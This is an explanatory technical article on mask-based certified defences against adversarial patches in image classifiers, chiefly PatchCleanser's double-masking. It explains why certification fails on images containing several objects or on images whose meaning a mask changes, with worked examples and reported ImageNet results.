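# Why mask-based certification fails on images with several objects and on images whose meaning a mask changes

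## How masking certifies an image classifier

Mask-based certification is a method for proving that an attacker who controls a small region of an image cannot change the label that an image classifier assigns to it. An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "toaster". The defender blanks out different blocks of the image, runs the classifier on each masked version, and compares the labels. If the classifier returns the right label for every combination of blocks that the method prescribes, then no sticker or painted square below a set size can change the final label, whatever it shows and wherever it sits. The proof therefore needs a classifier that still recognises the image with pieces missing. This is reasonable to expect for a photograph of one large dog, but much harder when a cat sits next to the dog or when a mask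 covers the digits on a speed-limit sign.

### The attack

Most early attacks on classifiers changed pixels all over the image by amounts too small to notice. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, instead covered one part of the image with a visible patch. They optimised a single patch over many training images, with random positions, sizes and rotations, to push a classifier towards a chosen class in almost any scene. They then printed the patch as a sticker and tested it on a table with a banana and a notebook. A standard classifier labelled a photograph of the scene "banana" with 97% confidence, but changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was on the table.

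They offered an explanation that they believed but did not test. A photograph may contain several items, but only one label is treated as correct in training, so the network has to learn to pick out the most salient item. The patch determines the prediction because it is more salient than any real object.

Designers of early defences tried to find the patch and remove it, but attackers who knew how a defence worked got past it. Researchers therefore turned to certified defences, whose guarantee holds against every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gave the masking approach the form that later work builds on.

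Their threat model, meaning the list of things the attacker may and may not do, is short. The attacker chooses one square region anywhere in the image and sets the pixels inside it to any values at all. Everything outside the region stays as it was. In symbols, let $x$ be the clean image and let $r$ be an array of the same size with 0 inside the chosen region and 1 elsewhere. The attacker can produce any image of the form

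$$x' = r \odot x + (1 - r) \odot z,$$

where $z$ is arbitrary content and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker also knows everything about the defence: the classifier's weights, the masks, the procedure. The defender knows one thing about the attacker, an upper limit on the size of the patch.

The guarantee no longer holds if the real patch is bigger than the assumed limit. A defender can allow for this by setting the limit higher than necessary. Xiang and colleagues found that clean accuracy hardly changes when the assumed area is four times the true one, though the share of images with a proof gradually falls. Assuming a single square patch is also a convention, which makes defences easier to compare, and relaxing it greatly reduces the share of images with a proof. On 500 images from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, that share was 68.2% against a square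 patch of 1% of the pixels and 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. It was 45.8% against two separate 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square.

### Masks that cover every possible patch

A mask is a block of pixels that the defender blanks out before running the classifier. One mask would be enough if the defender knew where the attacker's patch was. Because the defender does not know, the method uses a covering mask set, in which every allowed patch lies entirely under at least one mask. Covering only part of the patch is not enough, because the attacker still controls the part left visible.

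A single mask the size of the whole image is a covering set, but it is useless because it hides everything. The defender could instead use one patch-sized mask for each place the patch might be. For a patch 32 pixels wide on an image 224 pixels wide, that would take 193 × 193 = 37,249 masks, far too many to run through a classifier. A practical covering set lies between these extremes, and the arithmetic for choosing one is simplest along one axis.

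Take a strip of $n$ pixels and a patch of length $p$. The patch can start at $n - p + 1$ different pixels. A mask of length $m$ hides the whole patch for $m - p + 1$ of those starting points. Suppose the defender can afford $k$ masks and shifts each one $s$ pixels along from the last. Each mask then has to take care of $s$ starting points, so that no patch slips through between neighbours, and together the $k$ masks must account for all $n - p + 1$. This gives the stride and the mask size:

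$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Where the last mask would run over the edge, the defender pushes it back until it sits flush.

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per axis, the stride is 193/6 rounded up, which is 33, and the mask side is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks begin at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The mask at 0 hides every patch that starts between pixels 0 and 32, the mask at 33 hides those that start between 33 and 65, and so on. The last mask hides those that start between 160 and 192, of which the mask at 132 already hides those from 160 to 164. Using the same positions on the vertical axis gives 6 × 6 = 36 square masks.

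The patch in this example covers 1,024 of the image's 50,176 pixels, about 2%. Each mask covers 4,096, about 8%. Using only 36 masks therefore requires each one to hide four times the area that the attacker can change. With only two masks per axis, the same formulas give masks 128 pixels on a side, each covering nearly a third of the image. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues found that the defence could prove its answer correct for 44.3% of images with four masks, taking 79 milliseconds per image, and for 62.2% with 36 masks, taking 672 milliseconds.

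### Double-masking

Applying each of the 36 masks in turn guarantees that at least one masked image contains none of the attacker's patch, but the defender doesn't know which one. A majority vote can fail because, with the masks calculated above, about 95% of possible patch positions lie wholly under exactly one mask. The attacker may then influence the other 35 predictions and outvote the one made without the patch.

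Double-masking is PatchCleanser's procedure for finding it anyway. It runs as follows.

1. Apply each mask on its own and record the label. If all the labels are the same, return that label.
2. If they differ, find the majority label. Every mask under which the label differs from the majority is a disagreeing mask. Take the disagreeing masks one at a time: leave the mask in place, add each mask of the set on top of it, and record the labels again. If all the two-mask labels are the same, return that label.
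3. If no disagreeing mask passes this check, return the majority label from the first round.

The procedure can therefore end in three ways. The first-round labels all agree, the second round confirms a disagreeing mask, or the procedure returns the majority label. The second-round masks include the disagreeing mask itself, and applying the same mask twice has the same effect as applying it once. So if the two-mask labels are unanimous, they must match the label that the disagreeing mask gave on its own. The proof below uses this fact.

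Xiang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a picture of a dog. On the clean picture, every one-mask label is "dog" and the procedure stops there. On an attacked picture, most of the labels are "cat", but one mask gives "dog" and another gives "fox". The "dog" mask covers the whole patch. An ordinary picture of a dog still shows a dog when a second block is covered, so the label stays the same throughout the second round. The "fox" mask leaves part of the patch visible. When a second mask covers the rest, the label changes, so the second-round labels are not unanimous and the procedure rejects "fox". It returns "dog", although most of the one-mask labels were "cat".

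The procedure therefore chooses a label by whether it stays the same when more of the image is masked, and uses the number of masks that produced it only as a fallback. This is a sensible rule against patches because an attacker's label depends on pixels that some mask will hide. However, a wrong label produced by a single mask can overrule a correct majority if it stays the same under further masking, which matters when an image contains a second object.

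### Two-mask correctness and the proof

The guarantee rests on a property of the clean image, which Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. A classifier $F$ has it for an image $x$ with true label $y$ if

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for every pair of masks } m_0, m_1 \text{ in the set.}$$

The condition is that the classifier gives the true label whichever two masks the defender applies to the clean image. The two masks may be the same, so the condition also covers every single mask. It does not cover the unmasked image, because double-masking never runs the classifier on that image.

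The theorem is that if the mask set is covering and the classifier has two-mask correctness for an image, then double-masking returns the true label for every patched version of that image. The proof uses a mask $m^*$ that completely covers the attacker's patch. With $m^*$ applied, the attacked image and the clean image are identical. Any prediction made with $m^*$ in place is therefore a prediction about the clean image, and is correct by two-mask correctness.

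If all the first-round masks give the same label, that label is correct, because $m^*$ is one of those masks and gives the true label.

The procedure also cannot return a wrong label by confirming a disagreeing mask. Suppose some mask $m$ gives a wrong label in the first round. In the second round, the procedure adds every mask on top of $m$, including $m^*$, which covers the patch. Applying $m$ and $m^*$ together therefore gives the true label, while applying $m$ twice gives the same wrong label as before. Because these labels differ, the procedure rejects $m$.

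The remaining case is that the procedure returns the majority label. If that label is wrong, then $m^*$, which gives the true label, is a disagreeing mask, and the procedure must examine it before falling back on the majority. With $m^*$ in place, every second mask gives the true label, so $m^*$ passes and the procedure returns the true label instead of the majority label.

The argument does not depend on what the patch looks like or how the attacker found it. A 32-by-32-pixel colour patch has 3,072 adjustable values and 37,249 possible positions, which makes too many combinations to test. The defender instead checks a few hundred masked versions of one clean image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2022 procedure unchanged and gives the count for 36 masks. The classifier must be correct on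 all 666 predictions, which cover 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks.

Other procedures can rely on the same condition. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant in which masks that produce different labels are compared in pairs until one label remains. In the worst case, its computation grows with the number of masks, while double-masking's grows with the square of that number. The variant certifies the same images, because a mask that hides the patch never loses a comparison if two-mask correctness holds. Its clean accuracy is somewhat lower because it accepts a disagreeing mask's label on less evidence.

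### Certifying a test set

Checking two-mask correctness requires the true label, so researchers compute the certificate on labelled test images. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) describes two separate procedures for patch defences generally. An inference procedure predicts the label, and a certification procedure, which takes the true label as an input, is used only for evaluation. A camera in use runs only the inference procedure, which here is double-masking.

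The certified robust accuracy is the share of labelled test images that pass. On that test set, no attacker within the threat model can push the defended classifier's accuracy below it. For new images it is an estimate, as any test score is, and Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee individual images in the wild. Using the classifier's own answer in place of the missing true label does not provide that guarantee. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a patch changes the classifier's label for a certified image, the resulting test never certifies the attacked version.

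The headline result of 2022 uses the 224-pixel ImageNet images, 32-pixel patch and 36 masks from the calculation above. The classifier was a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small tiles and relates every tile to every other. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned it on images with random blocks blanked out. The defended classifier labeled 83.9% of unattacked test images correctly (its clean accuracy), and its certified robust accuracy was 62.1%.

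| Defence on ImageNet, one square patch of 2% of pixels | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with no defence | 84.8% | no certificate |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with ResMLP | 79.4% | 53.8% |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchGuard, the best earlier defence | 54.6% | 26.0% |

Earlier certified defences such as PatchGuard mostly relied on networks in which each feature depends on only a small window of the image, so that a patch could corrupt only a few features. That restriction made the networks poor classifiers even on clean images. Masking doesn't change the network, so the defended transformer loses less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is higher than the clean accuracy of any earlier certified defence.

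Xiang and colleagues report that their code and data earned a badge for reproduced results from USENIX, the association at whose security conference the work appeared. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) have since reported a higher figure, 75.5% for the same patch size, using a layout of masks that needs only one round. So far, only their own evidence supports that figure.

Xiang and colleagues optimised patches against the undefended transformer on 1,000 ImageNet images. Its accuracy fell to 1.7%, and to zero when the attack ran longer and tried ten positions instead of one. The defended classifier scored 77.2% on the images from the first attack and 69.9% on those from the second. Its certified accuracy on the 1,000 images was 63.6%. The attack was not designed to defeat double-masking, and a better one might lower the defended score further, but not below 63.6%.

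The defended classifier labels 83.9% of the ImageNet test images correctly when nobody attacks it, and 62.1% are certified. Every certified image is also labeled correctly without an attack, because the proof covers a patch that changes nothing. The difference of 21.8 points therefore consists of images that the classifier labels correctly but has no proof for. Double-masking can label a clean image correctly even when some masks produce a wrong label, because that label usually changes in the second round of masking and the classifier then returns the correct majority label. But an image is certified only if all 666 masked versions get the right label.

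## What it means when an image cannot be certified

An image has no certificate when the classifier mislabels at least one of its masked versions. This is a weaker statement than it may seem, and it is easy to confuse with two stronger ones. For a given image and defended classifier, the three statements are:

- The classifier mislabels the clean image.
- Some allowed patch makes the classifier return a wrong label.
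- The image has no certificate.

Each statement implies the one below it. An attacker can use a patch that changes nothing, so if the clean image is mislabelled, a successful attack already exists. No attack succeeds on a certified image, so an image with a successful attack cannot have a certificate. Neither implication holds in reverse. Xiang and colleagues therefore mark an image that fails the check as "possibly vulnerable" in their pseudocode.

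### Reading the gap between 83.9% and 62.1%

The defended transformer labels 21.8% of ImageNet test images correctly but cannot certify them. These images may or may not be open to attack. Accuracy against the best possible attacker is therefore between 62.1%, if a successful patch exists for every one of these images, and 83.9%, if none exists for any of them.

In the attack experiment on 1,000 images, the defended classifier was right on 69.9% of the images under the stronger attack, and 63.6% had a certificate. So a successful attack exists for at least 30.1% of the sample, none exists for 63.6%, and 6.3% remain undecided. At least four in five of the uncertified images were therefore vulnerable, counting those that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. A patch designed to defeat double-masking might succeed on some of the undecided images. Most of the missing certificates in this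 sample reflect a real weakness of the defended classifier, though a different defence might not have it.

The gap also appears in newer work. Zhou and colleagues measured PatchCURE, a 2024 masking defence designed to run faster, at 81.4% clean accuracy and 53.4% certified robust accuracy for the same patch size. The size of the gap depends partly on the condition that the defence checks. Their own defence, MRCert, requires the same label under every three masks instead of every two, because it is meant to certify images that may already contain a patch. On the same network, it had a similar clean accuracy of 81.3% but certified only 39.5% of the images.

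### Why a failed check does not prove that an attack exists

Two-mask correctness is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. A single failed pair of masks can be enough for an attack to succeed, but only if the classifier's other predictions also allow it.

A classifier may label a photograph of a dog "dog" under every pair of masks except $a$ and $b$, which together hide so much that it returns "cat". An attacker can then place a patch where only mask $a$ fully hides it, and design the patch to produce the label "toaster". In the first round, the classifier returns "dog" under mask $a$. If it returns "toaster" under the other 35 masks, "toaster" is the majority label and $a$ is the only mask that disagrees. In the second round, adding $b$ to $a$ changes the label to "cat", so the procedure rejects the one mask that fully hid the patch and returns "toaster".

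For an attack to exploit a failed pair of masks, the patch has to control the label under the other masks, some of which hide part of the patch. If it cannot, the image is safe even though the pair failed. For example, suppose an artificial classifier returns "dog" whenever less than 12% of the picture is blank and "cat" otherwise, and the photograph of the dog has no blank pixels. One mask and one patch can together blank out at most 10.2% of the picture, so every first-round label is "dog" whatever the attacker does, and double-masking returns "dog". But two masks that do not overlap blank out 16.3%, so the classifier returns "cat" and the image fails the check.

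Nobody would use such a classifier, since it labels every ordinary photograph a dog. Real classifiers react strongly to patches, which is probably why so few of the 1,000 sampled images remain undecided.

### A limit on every defence that must always answer

Some images are vulnerable whatever the defence does. The argument for this depends only on what the attacker may change, so it applies to any defence that must label every image, whether or not it uses masks.

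Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two clean images with different true labels $y_1$ and $y_2$. Suppose that they are identical except inside two regions, $A$ and $B$, each small enough for one patch to cover. Now make a third image $x'$ by taking $x_1$ and copying the content of $x_2$ into region $A$. This image differs from $x_1$ only inside $A$, so an attacker who starts from $x_1$ can produce it. It differs from $x_2$ only inside $B$, because region $A$ now matches, so an attacker who starts from $x_2$ can produce it as well. Writing $\mathcal{A}(x)$ for the set of images that an attacker can make from $x$,

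$$x' \in \mathcal{A}(x_1) \cap \mathcal{A}(x_2).$$

The defence receives only $x'$, which the attacker could have made from either image, and returns one label. That label cannot be both $y_1$ and $y_2$, so an attack succeeds on at least one of the two images and no defence can certify both. Choosing at random does not help, because the probabilities of returning $y_1$ and $y_2$ add up to at most one, so they cannot both be above a half.

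For example, two photographs of the same door could show the numbers 28 and 71, with each digit just small enough to fit under a patch. An attacker can produce 78 from either photograph by changing the first digit of 28 or the second digit of 71. A defence that answers with the visible number, 78, is wrong in both cases. If it answers 28 instead, it is wrong whenever the original number was 71.

Two images have an attacked version in common if and only if they differ only within the area two patches can cover. Zhou and colleagues also allow for two patches when they certify images that may already be patched, because adding a patch to a patched image can produce an image that differs from the clean original in two places.

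A defence that may raise an alarm instead of answering can avoid this limit by raising the alarm on $x'$, but it faces a looser one. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ only inside a single patch-sized region, the attacker can turn $x_1$ into an exact copy of $x_2$, and the defence cannot raise an alarm on that copy without also raising one on the clean image $x_2$.

How often the two-region limit matters depends on which images can occur. A test set of photographs taken in different places is unlikely to contain many pairs that match outside two small squares, so the argument limits certified accuracy on that set little or not at all. The limit matters more for a classifier in use. If a dog in a meadow is small enough to fit under a patch, there could be a photograph of the same meadow with a cat in the same spot, and a defence cannot certify both. If cats never went into that meadow, a defence designed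 with that information could still certify the dog. But the first photograph may not contain enough information to determine whether the second is possible.

### What masking loses beyond this limit

Double-masking has the same limit. When one mask covers region $A$ and another covers region $B$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ become the same masked picture. The classifier gives that picture one label, so at least one of the two images fails the check.

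But masks are larger than patches. In the standard ImageNet setting, with 32-pixel patches and 64-pixel masks, two patches can change at most 2,048 pixels, or about 4% of the image, while two masks can hide 8,192 pixels, or about 16%. Double-masking therefore cannot certify both of two images that differ only under two masks, even when no attack could turn them into the same image.

Neighbouring masks start 33 pixels apart, so two of them together can hide an object 97 pixels wide and 64 pixels high, about 12% of the image. The attacker's patch covers about a sixth of that object. Most objects remain recognisable with a sixth covered, so the attacker has to fool the classifier, which a different defence might prevent.

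Xiang and colleagues tested the defence against the same patch with different numbers of masks. They certified 44.3% of the images with four large masks and 62.2% with 36 smaller ones. The defence with 36 masks is provably safe on the additional images, so at least 17.9% of all the images lacked a certificate with four masks because of the masks' size.

Lyu and colleagues found the same trend with their own mask layout. Certified accuracy fell from 76% with 40-pixel masks to 62% with 120-pixel masks. Their four theorems are about how many masks are needed to cover every patch. They do not show that the voting rule returns the true label, so the figures are better evidence of how much large masks confuse a classifier than of how many images are safe.

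Masks exactly the size of the patch would remove this loss, but the check would then have to cover about 694 million pairs of masks per image.

### Four reasons why a masked picture gets the wrong label

One can find out what would repair a failed check by asking what a careful person sees in the masked picture that the classifier got wrong. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked at examples and distinguished two kinds of failure. In some pictures the masks hid the object beyond recognition, and the team concluded that no certificate was possible with that set of masks. In others the object was still recognisable but the classifier misread it, so the certified accuracy understated what was achievable. When they trained classifiers on harder masked pictures, more images passed the check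 with the same masks.

A person may also clearly see something other than the labelled class. This can happen in two ways, so there are four causes in all.

| What a person sees in the masked picture | Example | What would be needed to get the label right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing identifiable | A small bird lies wholly under a mask, and only sky is left | Smaller masks, or a correct guess from the background |
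| A competing object | A mask hides the dog, and the cat next to it is still visible | Some sign of the hidden dog |
| The same item as another class (a meaning change) | A mask hides the first digit of a 120 speed-limit sign, which now reads 20 | Some sign of the hidden digit |
| Still the right class | Masks hide the dog's legs, and the classifier returns "cat" | A better classifier |

The last case is the only one in which the classifier makes a mistake that a person would not make. When nothing identifiable is left, the classifier still has to return a label, which may be correct because of the background. The resulting certificate is valid, because the proof requires only that the label is correct.

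One image can fail for several of these reasons, since different pairs of masks hide different things. Training the classifier to recognise a dog without its legs does not certify the image if another pair of masks leaves only the cat visible. Failures with the same cause can also differ in whether the two-region limit applies. For example, the attacker's patch can hide a bird 30 pixels wide, but only the defender's masks can hide one that is 60 pixels wide and tall.

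A photograph of an open laptop is harder to sort if the classifier's list contains both "laptop" and "keyboard". Suppose two masks hide the screen and the classifier returns "keyboard". If the touchpad and hinge are still visible, a careful person would probably still say "laptop", so the mistake is the classifier's. If the masks hide those too, the person sees a keyboard. The case could then count as a competing object, because a keyboard is a thing in its own right, or as the same item under another class, because this keyboard is part of the laptop.

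The clean photograph can show whether a mask left a competing object visible or changed the image's meaning. The keyboard was already visible before masking, so it counts as a competing object. The speed-limit sign never showed 20, so the mask changed its meaning. The difference affects which remedies could work. A classifier allowed to list everything in the image could correctly report both a laptop and a keyboard, but "20" would be wrong on any list for that sign. Sorting images this way still relies on human judgement, and two people may disagree about how much of a laptop must be visible for it to count as one.

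### Object size and object class

Xiang and colleagues measured how certified accuracy varies with the size and class of the object, but they did not sort failed images by cause. For size, they used the total area that ImageNet's bounding boxes, the rectangles drawn around objects, cover in each image as a share of its pixels. This measure is rough because a box includes some background and several scattered objects can add up to a large area.

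Certified accuracy against the 2% patch was generally higher for images with larger objects. This was expected, because a patch can hide a small object completely, as a 32-pixel square does in the paper's photographs. The two-region limit may well apply to images where this can happen. Masks extend the problem to larger objects, because two masks can sometimes hide an object that takes up 10% of the image, which is too large for a patch to hide.

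Certified accuracy varied widely between classes. It was high for most classes and reached 100% for some, including African hunting dog, hamster, rapeseed and yellow lady's slipper (an orchid). For others, including Appenzeller (a dog breed) and screen, it was only 4%, or about two images, since the test set has 50 images per class on average. Xiang and colleagues also plotted the average object size for each class and concluded that size alone does not account for the differences. They do not explain the low accuracies, and leave that to future work.

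The per-class figures do not show that masks cause the failures either. A classifier that confuses Appenzellers with a similar breed would mislabel many clean photographs of them, and certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. To distinguish this cause from the others, one would need to know the clean accuracy of each class and examine the masked pictures that the classifier got wrong.

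## Images with two or more objects of different classes

For example, a photograph might show a small dog and a large cat but be labelled "dog" in the test set. The image is 224 by 224 pixels. The dog fills a 50 by 50 pixel square and the cat a 150 by 150 pixel square, so the cat covers nine times the area. The cat is a competing object because the classifier may predict "cat" once a mask covers the dog. The defender uses the standard 36 masks, each 64 by 64 pixels, against a 32 by 32 pixel patch.

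The example also assumes that the classifier returns "dog" whenever at least half of the dog is visible. A classifier could learn this if most of its training photographs of dogs with cats were labeled "dog". A classifier that returned the class of the larger animal would return "cat" for the unmasked photograph, so masking would not cause the mistake.

### Which masks hide the dog

Suppose the dog occupies columns 5 to 54 and rows 105 to 154, and the cat occupies columns 70 to 219 and rows 40 to 189. One of the 36 masks, which we call the "dog mask", covers columns 0 to 63 and rows 99 to 162. It hides the whole dog and none of the cat. Every other mask leaves at least half of the dog visible.

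The photograph can be certified only if the classifier returns "dog" on all 666 masked versions. The mask that covers the dog appears in 36 of them, once alone and 35 times with another mask. In those 36 versions the dog is hidden and most of the cat is visible. The classifier must choose one label from its list, and "cat" is the obvious choice, as it probably would be for a person. But the label in the test set is "dog", so all 36 versions fail the check and the photograph is not certified.

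The dog's exact position matters little for this result. If the 50-pixel square were equally likely to be anywhere in the image, a single mask would cover it completely in 26% of positions, and some pair of masks would in 76%. In the remaining positions, the best pair leaves a strip at most 9 pixels wide, or 18% of the dog. To keep the certificate, a classifier would have to recognise a dog from that strip with a whole cat in view.

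### Double-masking returns "cat" with no attacker present

The defended classifier labels many uncertified images correctly, but not this one.

In the first round, the classifier returns "dog" under 35 masks and "cat" only under the mask that hides the dog. In the second round, the procedure keeps this disagreeing mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. A second mask can cover at most 4,096 of the cat's 22,500 pixels, or 18%, so the classifier probably returns "cat" every time. The second-round labels are then unanimous, and the procedure returns "cat", even though nobody has attacked the photograph and the undefended classifier correctly labels it "dog".

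Double-masking gives this answer because the same labels could come from an attack. If the photograph showed only a cat, and an attacker had placed a patch in the area covered by the dog mask to produce the label "dog", the classifier could return the same 35 "dog" labels and one stable "cat" label. Double-masking always treats this pattern as an attack.

This clean error has stricter conditions than a refused certificate. One mask must hide enough of the dog, whereas the certificate fails even if it takes two masks to do so. The label "cat" must also survive every second mask, and having many similar classes can accidentally prevent this. ImageNet lists several kinds of cat as separate classes, so a second mask over the cat's face might change "tabby" to "Egyptian cat". The second-round labels would then differ, and the procedure would reject the mask over the dog and return the majority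 label, "dog".

Xiang and colleagues knew that a disagreeing mask can produce a wrong answer on a clean image, which is partly why they prefer double-masking to the variant that compares masks in pairs. The variant makes the same mistake on the dog-and-cat photograph. When it compares the dog mask with any other mask, it applies both, which hides the dog. The classifier then returns "cat", so the dog mask wins every comparison.

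They also suggest that a larger set of masks makes such errors rarer, because a wrong label must then stay the same under more second-round masks. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, clean accuracy was 85.4% with the larger set, which protects against any rectangle of 1% of the pixels, and 84.2% with the set for a 1% square. The difference is only six images, and the explanation is a conjecture. More masks would not help with the dog-and-cat photograph unless one of them hid enough of the cat to change the photograph's label.

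### The same photograph under newer defences

MRCert, which Zhou and colleagues built to certify images that may already contain a patch, has a similar weakness. When the two-mask labels differ from the unmasked label, it looks for a first mask under which the label stays the same after any two further masks are added. With the standard masks, only the dog mask can qualify, because if any other mask comes first, adding the dog mask changes the label from "dog" to "cat". Two further masks cover at most 36% of the cat. If the classifier still recognises the cat, MRCert returns "cat".

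The defended classifier may even certify the answer "cat". It does so if the label stays the same under any three masks added to the dog mask. Three masks cover at most 55% of the cat. The certificate then correctly guarantees that no single patch can change the defended classifier's answer, but that answer is still wrong according to the test set. Zhou and colleagues state that their theory concerns robustness and not correctness, and they assume that the undefended classifier labels the clean image correctly. Here it does, returning "dog", but this does not prevent the defended classifier from returning "cat".

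CertMask uses only one round of masks, arranged so that every possible patch lies under exactly $k$ of them, with $k = 6$ in the main experiments. If the labels differ and one class appears exactly $k$ times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority label. Lyu and colleagues neither discuss images with several objects nor show failures on them, but their rule can be applied to an image that shows a cat and a dog, where the dog is small enough to fit under a patch. Exactly six masks are then sure to hide the dog completely. If the classifier returns "cat" under those six and "dog" under all the others, CertMask returns "cat". If the classifier also returns "cat" under a seventh mask, which leaves only the dog's tail in view, "cat" appears seven times instead of six, and CertMask returns the majority label, "dog".

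Lyu and colleagues' experiments with different values of $k$ suggest that labels from a few masks overturn correct majorities. With $k = 1$, a label that appears under only one mask can win, and clean accuracy on ImageNet was 82.0%, against 84.5% with $k = 6$ and 84.8% with no defence. They attribute the rise to a higher $k$ needing fewer masks, but their own formula gives more masks as $k$ increases, so the voting rule is a more likely explanation. They also tried applying one set of masks six times, which turns every lone label into six copies, and clean accuracy was again 82.0%. These errors can come from any masked image that the classifier misclassifies, so they do not show how many of the images contained a second object.

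### What the loss of clean accuracy can show

PatchCleanser's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 83.9%, only 0.9 percentage points below the undefended transformer's. That difference is the share of images that the defence changes from right to wrong, minus the share it changes from wrong to right. A small difference therefore does not show that photographs like the dog and cat are rare, or that double-masking seldom gets them wrong.

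Double-masking can also correct an error. Suppose that a photograph labelled "dog" shows a large dog with a small tennis ball, and the undefended classifier returns "tennis ball". Masking the ball changes the prediction to "dog". Every second mask leaves most of the dog in view, so the prediction stays the same and double-masking returns "dog". Double-masking tends to favour an object that is too large for masks to hide, which helps when the label names that object and hurts when it names a smaller one.

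The comparison also mixes the effect of the masks with that of training, because only the defended network had practice on images with blanked-out blocks. Xiang and colleagues also report results for defended networks without it:

| Network and dataset | No defence | Defended, ordinary training | Defended, trained on images with blank blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 84.8% | 83.6% | 83.9% |
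| ResNet, ImageNet | 82.3% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| ResMLP, ImageNet | 80.2% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 94.3% | 97.8% |

With ordinary training, double-masking lowers the transformer's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.2 points, or about 600 of the 50,000 test images. The defended network is wrong on 16.4% of the images. From the accuracies alone, we can conclude only that the defence changed between 1.2% and 16.4% of the predictions from right to wrong. The share is probably near the lower end, since the undefended transformer must also get many of the 16.4% wrong.

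A network that handles masks poorly can lose clean accuracy even when images rarely contain a second object, so second objects are not necessarily the cause of a loss. The last row of the table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, where most pictures show one object. With ordinary training, double-masking lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy there by 4.0 points, more than three times its loss on ImageNet. Training on blanked-out images recovered most of that loss.

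The small net loss shows that a user who cares only about average accuracy on images like ImageNet's loses little accuracy by adding the defence. That result would not carry over to a camera that mostly sees small labelled objects beside larger ones, because the errors would mostly go in one direction.

### Changing the objects and the label

Small changes to the example can make it certifiable or make certification impossible for any defence. If two images have different labels and differ only inside two patch-sized regions, no defence can certify both.

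This limit does not explain the failure with the 50-pixel dog, because two patches can cover at most 2,048 of the dog's 2,500 pixels and so cannot turn the photograph into one of the cat alone. If the dog is only 30 pixels wide, a single patch can replace it with background. The limit then applies if the same scene could occur without the dog and with the label "cat".

Suppose instead that both animals are large and stand side by side, each 110 pixels wide and 150 high. Two masks can cover at most half of the dog, and a person would recognise both animals in every masked picture. The certificate can still fail, because a mask over the dog's head may make the classifier choose the cat. But the clean error is less likely than with a small dog, because a second mask over the cat's head may change the label back to "dog", and the procedure then rejects the disagreeing mask.

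With a second 50-pixel dog in the top left corner, the procedure can label the clean photograph correctly, but certification still fails. Each single mask leaves at least one dog in view, so the first-round labels can all be "dog". Certification also requires the label "dog" under every pair of masks, and one pair hides both dogs and leaves the cat. With a third dog below the other two, no pair hides all three. Competing objects are therefore less of a problem for classes that usually appear in groups, as long as no pair of masks can hide the whole group.

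If the test set had labeled the original photograph "cat", double-masking's answer would be correct, but certification would still fail because the same classifier would return "dog" for most of the masked versions. A classifier more likely to return "cat" could be certified under that label if it still returned "cat" with the dog in full view and two masks covering 36% of the cat.

Other objects in an image can support the label instead of competing with it. In a photograph labelled "puck", the puck may be only ten pixels wide, but the players, sticks and ice may be enough for the classifier to return "puck" under every pair of masks. The image then has a valid certificate even though the masks hid the puck in many of the checks. The limit on every defence still applies if the same rink could appear without a puck and with the label "scoreboard". A classifier that returns "puck" for both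 images can be certified only on the one labelled "puck".

| Photograph and label | Does certification fail? | Does the limit on every defence apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 50-pixel dog and 150-pixel cat, "dog" | Yes, one mask leaves only the cat | No, two patches cannot hide the dog |
| 30-pixel dog and the same cat, "dog" | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, if the scene could occur without the dog and with the label "cat" |
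| Large dog and large cat, "dog" | Only if covering part of the dog changes the answer | No, two patches cover at most 12% of the dog |
| Two 50-pixel dogs and a cat, "dog" | Yes, one pair of masks hides both dogs | No, two patches cannot hide both dogs |
| 50-pixel dog and 150-pixel cat, "cat" | Yes, if the classifier prefers the dog; otherwise perhaps not | No, two patches cover at most 9% of the cat |
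| Small puck among hockey players, "puck" | No, if the players and rink are enough | Yes, if the scene could occur without the puck and with another label |

The last column covers only attacks that make the labelled object disappear. Two patches might also make a dog look like a similar animal by changing its head and tail, and the limit could then apply for a reason unrelated to the cat.

### How many ImageNet photographs are like this

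In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) checked how well ImageNet's single labels fit its images. They collected new human annotations for the validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers normally use for testing, and found that the original labels were no longer the best predictors of the new ones. Recent classifiers also showed substantially smaller gains on the new labels than on the original labels.

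This is good evidence that some answers counted as errors on ImageNet are reasonable descriptions of the photograph. It does not show what share of images contain a competing object, because an original label can also be wrong or too narrow when the picture contains only one object. Even an exact count of photographs with several objects would not be enough to count failed certificates, which also depend on the size of each object and which one the classifier prefers, as the dog, cat and puck examples show.

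The certified accuracy is 62.1%, so competing objects can be responsible for a missing certificate on at most 37.9% of the test images. That 37.9% also includes images that the classifier mislabels without any masks and images that fail certification for other reasons.

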